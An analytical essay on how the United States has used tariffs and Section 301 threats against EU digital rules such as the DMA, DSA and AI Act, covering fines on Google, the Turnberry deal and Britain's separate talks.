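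The United States has linked its steel tariffs to the EU's technology rules. In November 2025, when European steel and aluminium faced a 50 percent American tariff, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer visited Brussels. Lutnick said that if the EU rolled back those rules, "we will come up with a cool steel and aluminum deal", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). Linking the two issues can bring pressure from outside the technology industry, since German steel companies and their workers can press Berlin, which can press the European Commission. Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025) reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, replied that the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation".

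In its headline, *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees* (Corlin, 2025) describes the demand as softer enforcement, which is easier to trade away than the law itself. Parliament and the member states would have to vote in public to amend the DMA. The Commission can open a case later or impose a smaller fine without changing any text, and outsiders would find such a concession hard to detect. The Commission also negotiates trade for the whole EU, and its members take major decisions together, so the trade commissioner can object to the timing of a fine.

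### How a Section 301 case runs

Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the US Trade Representative can retaliate against a foreign practice that breaks a trade agreement, or against one that is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens American commerce. Feng (冯, 2026) points out in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* that commerce includes services and investment. Rules on digital platforms therefore qualify. An "unreasonable" practice need not break any international obligation, so a case against the DMA could succeed without proof that the law discriminates.

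A company can petition for an investigation, or the Trade Representative can start one himself. His office (USTR) must ask the foreign government for consultations. It then collects written comments and holds a hearing. In a 2026 case about what Germany pays for new medicines, USTR took comments until 10 August and scheduled the hearing for 22 September. USTR normally has 12 months from the start of an investigation to decide whether the practice meets the legal test. If it does, USTR can impose tariffs, including on goods unrelated to the dispute, or fees and restrictions on services. It can suspend these measures if the governments settle.

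France has been through most of these steps over its 3 percent tax on the revenue of large digital companies. The United States opened the case in July 2019 and concluded in December that the tax discriminated against American firms. In July 2020 it announced a 25 percent tariff on about $1.3 billion of French goods, including cosmetics and handbags, which would have raised up to $325 million a year. It suspended the tariff before collecting any of it, while governments negotiated over global tax rules.

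France still had the tax in June 2026, when President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on French wine to make France drop it. But Greer told reporters that American pressure had helped to stop a proposed rise to 6 percent, according to The Korea Times (2026). He said he was looking for negotiated outcomes and did not want investigations that led to "tariffs just for tariffs' sake". The French case is consistent with that aim, since the threat seems to have limited the tax without ending it.

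DW reports that Trump has relied more heavily on Section 301 since the Supreme Court ruled that he had exceeded his powers with his 2025 tariffs. Under Section 301, the same office investigates a foreign practice, decides whether it is unfair and negotiates the settlement, so opening a case is already a bargaining move. It can be a strong one because the EU sells more than €500 billion of goods a year to the United States. If sales did not fall, one extra percentage point of tariff on all those goods would cost over €5 billion a year, more than five times the DMA fine that the Commission imposed on Google in July 2026. American importers and shoppers would pay part of that.

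### What the joint statement says and omits

Trump and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced the Turnberry deal in July 2025, and the two sides set out its terms on 21 August in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025). The United States capped its tariffs on most European goods at 15 percent, and the EU promised to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods. The German Marshall Fund (GMF, 2025) notes that the statement is not legally binding.

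Both sides "commit to address unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which telecoms companies want to charge firms such as Netflix and Google for carrying their traffic. Neither side will impose customs duties on electronic transmissions.

The statement does not mention the DMA, the AI Act or the Digital Services Act (DSA). It does name the EU's deforestation regulation, its carbon import levy and two laws on companies' sustainability duties, and in each case the EU promised to address American concerns. The omission suggests that the EU refused to make a similar promise about its digital laws. The word "unjustified" allowed both governments to sign, because Washington can apply it to the DMA and Brussels can deny that it fits. South Korea conceded more. Its deal commits it not to discriminate against American companies in digital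 services policy, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank whose funders include several large technology companies.

In the statement, the EU says it intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and plans to adopt technology security requirements "in line with those of the United States" to keep the technology from leaking to hostile countries. The statement contains nothing about testing AI models or reporting accidents.

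### From the joint statement to the Google fine

The ambiguity lasted less than a week. By 26 August the Commission had rejected Trump's claim that its digital rules discriminated against American companies, according to PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Trump’s Claims of Bias in Digital Services Rules* (2025). On 5 September it fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising technology. Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation the same day (The Washington Times, 2025).

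In December the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the DSA. Less than two weeks later, USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European services and named companies that might be affected, including SAP, DHL and Mistral AI, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Mistral had nothing to do with the fine, so its inclusion shows that a trade dispute about platforms could hurt the developer many Europeans hope will bring AI independence. Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025) reports that the threat also extended to other countries that copy the EU's approach.

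Ratification of the trade deal stalled for reasons largely unrelated to technology. The European Parliament froze its work on the deal after Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland. After the Supreme Court's ruling, the United States reimposed tariffs on other legal grounds, and in March 2026 the Commission estimated that 7 percent of EU exports faced rates above the agreed cap, Euronews reported.

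Parliament approved the deal on 16 June 2026 by 440 votes to 151, with 50 abstentions (Stan, 2026, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*). It added some protection by having the EU's concessions expire in December 2029 and letting the EU suspend them if the United States has not carried out its side by the end of 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Council completed the process on 25 June (EUbusiness, 2026, *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal*). Within days, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on any country that taxes American technology companies' digital services (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*).

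On 21 July Reuters reported that 25 members of Congress had written to Trump asking him to act against EU tech rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). They wanted a Section 301 investigation of the DMA and the DSA, which they said fell unfairly on companies such as Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

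Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. It found that Google favoured its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services in search results and stopped app developers from telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere. Greer said in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) that real dialogue about the DMA "can only take place during a ceasefire". On 24 July Trump announced an immediate Section 301 investigation and said the United States was not a "piggybank" for Europe. *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine* (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026) reports that the Commission welcomed Greer's reference to dialogue and promised to preserve its regulatory autonomy.

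### Where the dispute stands

It is unclear whether the US Trade Representative ever formally opened the case that Trump announced. The legal timetable starts when the Trade Representative decides to investigate, not when the president posts about a case.

In October 2026 the United States repeated that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and some other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026). The report relied on two unnamed sources. The Commission had passed the message on to national governments and declined to comment.

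Washington has also found other grounds for tariffs. On 23 July, the day of the Google fine, it announced tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on dozens of economies over alleged forced labour. The EU did not retaliate, because it considered the new rate to be within the 15 percent cap. In late November USTR (2026) concluded that 14 economies had unreasonable excess manufacturing capacity. It proposed a 15 percent tariff on EU goods and invited comments until 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). That tariff may fit under the cap if it replaces the existing ones, but it will not if USTR adds it to them.

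These cases make it harder to know what the EU would gain from a digital concession. If it softened the DMA in return for lower US tariffs on its steel, Washington could still raise tariffs over factories, forced labour or the carbon levy, which USTR is also examining, according to Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*.

### The offer of an AI partnership

On 25 June 2026, while Washington's ban on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models was still in force, American media reported that the US government had proposed an AI partnership to the EU. Li's (李) *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系，聚焦监管协调与供应链安全* describes the three aims of the one-page draft as regulation that favours innovation, cooperation on developing and exporting AI technology, and investment in both directions. The draft also stressed secure supplies of minerals, energy and chips. None of the three aims mentions testing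 models for dangerous capabilities.

Officials briefed the member states' ambassadors that week, and some governments worried that the partnership would mainly promote American AI. They had good reason to be cautious, because the United States was inviting them to rely on technology it had cut off 13 days earlier.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the same day that the EU had recently held talks in Washington about the ban. Lutnick lifted the ban five days later, but there is no sign that the talks influenced him. The talks also led to no announced promise of a warning before any future ban. No signed version of the partnership has become public.

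The EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, on 25 June. Sweden and Finland had already joined, and the Commission wanted the EU to take part as a whole to avoid a split. France had been the most hesitant large member state. In November Washington tried to turn the group into a wider economic security pact, which was to be endorsed at a meeting in San Francisco. EU countries objected to vague definitions, to the wording on superintelligence and to the risk to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Their concern about autonomy is reasonable, because if the EU signed a general promise of innovation-friendly regulation, Washington could later cite it against the AI Act, much as it can now cite the phrase about "unjustified" digital barriers against the DMA.

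### Does Washington treat safety rules differently?

One might expect the Trump administration to attack European competition rules as discriminatory but to see some AI safety work as a shared security interest, and its trade complaints mostly fit this pattern. The October warning concerned the DMA, the lawmakers' letter concerned the DMA and the DSA, and Greer did not mention the AI Act in his July statement. In the joint statement, both governments treated protecting AI technology as a common task.

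But American officials have also opposed European AI rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice for the AI Act.

Timing may explain much of the difference. The Commission could fine companies under the DMA from 2024, but could not fine AI developers for breaking the AI Act's rules on models until August 2026. Washington had less urgent reason to target a law that had not yet cost American companies anything. Its response to the first large AI Act fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would be a much better test of whether it sees safety regulation as different from competition law.

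Greer has also argued against competition rules on security grounds. In July he said the DMA decisions that open Android to rival AI assistants and require Google to share search data posed "serious risks for the privacy and security of users". He also called them forced technology transfer and theft of intellectual property. He made the security argument in a trade statement in which he also complained about a state-backed loan to Airbus. An AI agent with deep access to a phone can be dangerous, but Greer did not mention that the DMA lets Google take necessary and proportionate measures to protect Android.

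Washington does not object to competition enforcement as such. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, points out that American and European officials have won similar cases over Google's app store. He argues that the two sides' policies are converging, but that distrust, especially since the Greenland dispute, prevents officials from cooperating openly.

| | Competition rules, mainly the DMA | AI Act duties on models |
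|---|---|---|
| In the 2025 joint statement | Not named | Not named |
| American complaint | Targets American companies; fines are excessive | Burdens developers and slows innovation |
| Link to tariffs | Explicit, through steel | None known |
| American offer | Lower tariffs for softer enforcement | Partnership on innovation-friendly rules and supply chains |
| Comparable American action | Antitrust cases against the same companies | Voluntary testing; export controls |
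| EU position | The law is not negotiable, but talks continue | The law stays; cooperation is welcome |

The expected contrast between competition and safety is therefore only partly right. The US administration accepts safety work that it runs itself or that companies join voluntarily. It resists giving foreign officials the power to compel an American company, whether for competition or safety. If that is correct, an AI Office order to withdraw an American model would probably cause as much anger as a DMA fine.

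### Do the rules discriminate against American companies?

American officials base their case mainly on which companies the laws cover. Greer said that thresholds in EU digital laws often affect "almost exclusively US companies", according to Eunews (2025). Five of the DMA's seven gatekeepers are American, namely Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Booking.com could be counted as a sixth because its parent company is American. The seventh gatekeeper is ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

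The Commission answers that the rules apply to every company, regardless of origin. This is accurate, but under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, a law that treats all companies identically on paper can still discriminate if it changes the conditions of competition in favour of domestic suppliers. The list of companies covered therefore matters less than whether the criteria serve a purpose other than favouring European companies and whether comparable European companies fall outside the rules.

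The DMA's criteria are financial size, number of users and how long a company has had them. They make sense for a law about dependence, since a small platform cannot make many businesses dependent on it. The choice of services is more open to the criticism that Europe regulated those in which Americans lead and omitted those in which Europeans do well. Spotify is worth more than €75 billion, but music streaming is not a core platform service. SAP is worth even more, and most of its business software is not covered either. However, the same omissions benefit Netflix and Salesforce, which are American, and few businesses need Spotify to reach their customers the way app developers need Apple.

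The best evidence of intent is a remark by Andreas Schwab, the German member who steered the DMA through the European Parliament. He told the Financial Times in 2021 that the law should concentrate on the five largest American companies and perhaps China's Alibaba. He did not want to add a European gatekeeper merely to please President Biden. The remark shows that he knew whom the law would affect. It is weaker evidence that he wanted to protect European rivals, because there were hardly any in search, mobile operating systems or social networks.

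Enforcing European competition law could also benefit American companies such as OpenAI, which stands to gain from access to Android, WhatsApp and Google's search data. ByteDance has been a gatekeeper under the DMA since 2023, so Trump's claim that such laws give Chinese companies "a complete pass" is wrong about the DMA.

European companies also pay large fines under other competition rules. In 2017 the Commission fined the Swedish truckmaker Scania €880 million for its part in a cartel, almost the same as Google's fine in July 2026. Antitrust fines reduce what member states pay into the EU budget and do not give the Commission more money to spend. On this evidence the DMA has a very unequal effect, as its drafters foresaw, but the case that they designed it to help European competitors is weak.

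The charge is weaker still against the AI Act's rules on the most capable models. According to *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, an ITIF article (Nagrath, 2026), seven of the 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the Act's computing threshold are American, one is European, and four are from elsewhere. The threshold also covers Mistral, the only European developer likely to want an exemption.

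### The cost of complying with the AI Act

Nagrath's main argument is that American companies will bear most of the cost of the Act, because American-built chatbots receive more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic, while Chinese ones receive 0.03 percent. She adds that Chinese rivals can spend the money they save on research or on markets in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

The first part is true, but it mostly reflects how much American companies sell in Europe. The second part leaves out that the duties do not shrink with a company's sales, so a Chinese company that offers a systemic-risk model in the EU must do the same work with much less European revenue to pay for it. It can avoid the expense only by staying out of Europe, which an American company could also do.

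Her argument about fines is stronger. The Act sets maximum fines as a share of a company's worldwide turnover, including income that has nothing to do with AI. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, and a projected $13 billion a year from AI. She uses the Act's highest cap of 7 percent, but that applies to prohibited practices. The 3 percent cap for breaches of the model rules would allow a fine of:

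0.03 × $281.7 billion = about $8.5 billion

Microsoft's maximum fine of $8.5 billion is 65 percent of its projected yearly AI revenue, and part of that revenue comes from renting out computers, which the model rules do not cover. A specialised developer with the same AI revenue would face a maximum of about $390 million. The difference is hard to justify if the two companies caused the same danger. However, a limit based only on AI revenue would barely deter a company that gives its AI away to sell something else, and accountants could easily make that revenue look smaller. The maximum is also a poor guide to what companies will pay, because Microsoft would face it only if the Commission chose the highest amount and defended it in court.

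Nagrath concludes that Europe should simplify its rules and cooperate more with Washington. The EU had already simplified the Act that summer but did not relax the duties that matter most to American frontier developers.

### Has American pressure changed enforcement?

The table compares moments of American pressure with what the Commission did soon afterwards.

| American pressure | What the Commission did |
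|---|---|
| Trump announces worldwide tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Fines Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA, 23 April |
| EU waits for lower American car tariffs, early September 2025 | Holds back a Google antitrust fine for a few days, then imposes €2.95 billion |
| Steel offer, 24 November 2025 | Opens AI cases against Meta and Google, and fines X €120 million, in December |
| USTR threatens European service companies, December 2025 | Opens DMA proceedings on Android and Google's search data, January 2026 |
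| Lawmakers ask for a Section 301 case, July 2026 | Fines Google €890 million two days after the letter is reported |
| Trump announces a Section 301 case, 24 July 2026 | Designates ChatGPT under the DSA and sends the first AI Act requests, by 1 September |

The Commission did not stop. ITIF (2026) complained in July that the EU's general approach to American companies "has not changed". ITIF wants Washington to press harder, so it has an interest in calling earlier pressure a failure, but the list of cases supports its claim.

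The best evidence that trade affected the timing of enforcement comes from September 2025. The Commission had planned to announce the Google fine on 1 September but delayed it, though only by four days. News agencies reported that trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič had objected because the United States had not yet lowered its car tariffs.

The Commission opened DMA investigations of Apple, Meta and Google on the same day in March 2024. The law sets a target of 12 months, but the Commission fined Apple and Meta after 13 months and Google only after 28. It is hard to tell why the Google case took longer. Trade worries may have played a part, but Google also repeatedly offered to change its search results, and the Commission had to ask hotels, airlines and comparison sites whether each version was good enough.

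Fear of the US government's reaction may also have kept the fines low. The July fine on Google was roughly 0.25 percent of its parent company Alphabet's 2025 revenue of about $400 billion, against a legal maximum of 10 percent. The amount may also reflect legal caution, because the DMA is new, the courts have not yet ruled on how large a fine can be, and a modest fine is easier to defend. The order to change the product may matter more to Google's competitors than the fine.

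The Commission's tone has changed more clearly. In April 2026 Euronews reported that the EU had spent recent months stressing cooperation with Washington rather than fines. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes Greer as saying that month that the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever". The €890 million fine three months later suggests that the friendlier language did not stop the Google case.

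Eunews described the November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act as a friendly gesture to American multinationals. But European industry had been asking for a delay for its own reasons, and the final law gave more relief to European manufacturers and employers than to frontier AI developers, so it was poorly designed if the EU meant it mainly as a concession to Washington.

Pressure seems to have delayed one decision slightly and may have reduced some fines. Nobody outside the Commission can tell whether it also discouraged officials from opening cases, because a decision not to open a case would leave no public record.

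The EU could also respond with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, which allows tariffs or limits on services and investment when a foreign government uses or threatens trade measures to force a change in EU policy. The demand to soften the DMA in return for lower steel tariffs comes close to that definition. A qualified majority of member states would first have to agree that coercion had occurred, and countries with large exports to the United States have more to lose from saying so.

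### Britain's separate talks

Britain negotiates separately from the EU and has had better tariff terms. Its May 2025 deal left most British goods facing a 10 percent tariff, compared with 15 percent for the EU. The following month, the United States doubled its steel tariff to 50 percent but kept the British rate at 25 percent. Britain kept its 2 percent digital services tax, which raises about £800 million a year and was contentious in the talks, according to DW's *Digital taxes put US-EU trade talks under pressure*.

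In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. It includes a partnership between Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart to develop ways to measure what advanced models can do. The partnership is the clearest case of Washington treating safety work as a shared security interest. It fits the administration's preferences well because the British institute has no power to fine a company or withdraw a model.

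However, the memorandum depended on progress in the wider trade talks. In December 2025 Washington paused work on the technology deal, reportedly out of frustration with Britain over the digital tax and food standards. Washington could thus withhold AI cooperation in a dispute about other matters. The EU has little such cooperation to lose, since it has no comparable agreement. Trump's June 2026 threat against countries with digital services taxes applied to Britain as much as to France.

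British competition enforcement has become gentler in tone, and as in Brussels, the reasons are hard to separate. In January 2025 the government replaced the chairman of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) with a former head of Amazon's British business. Ministers said they wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, and had begun pressing them to do so before Trump returned to office. The CMA still gave Apple and Google strategic market status that October, a few weeks after the technology deal. The CMA sets requirements for each company separately and can introduce them gradually, so Britain can adjust to American objections without amending its law or admitting a concession.
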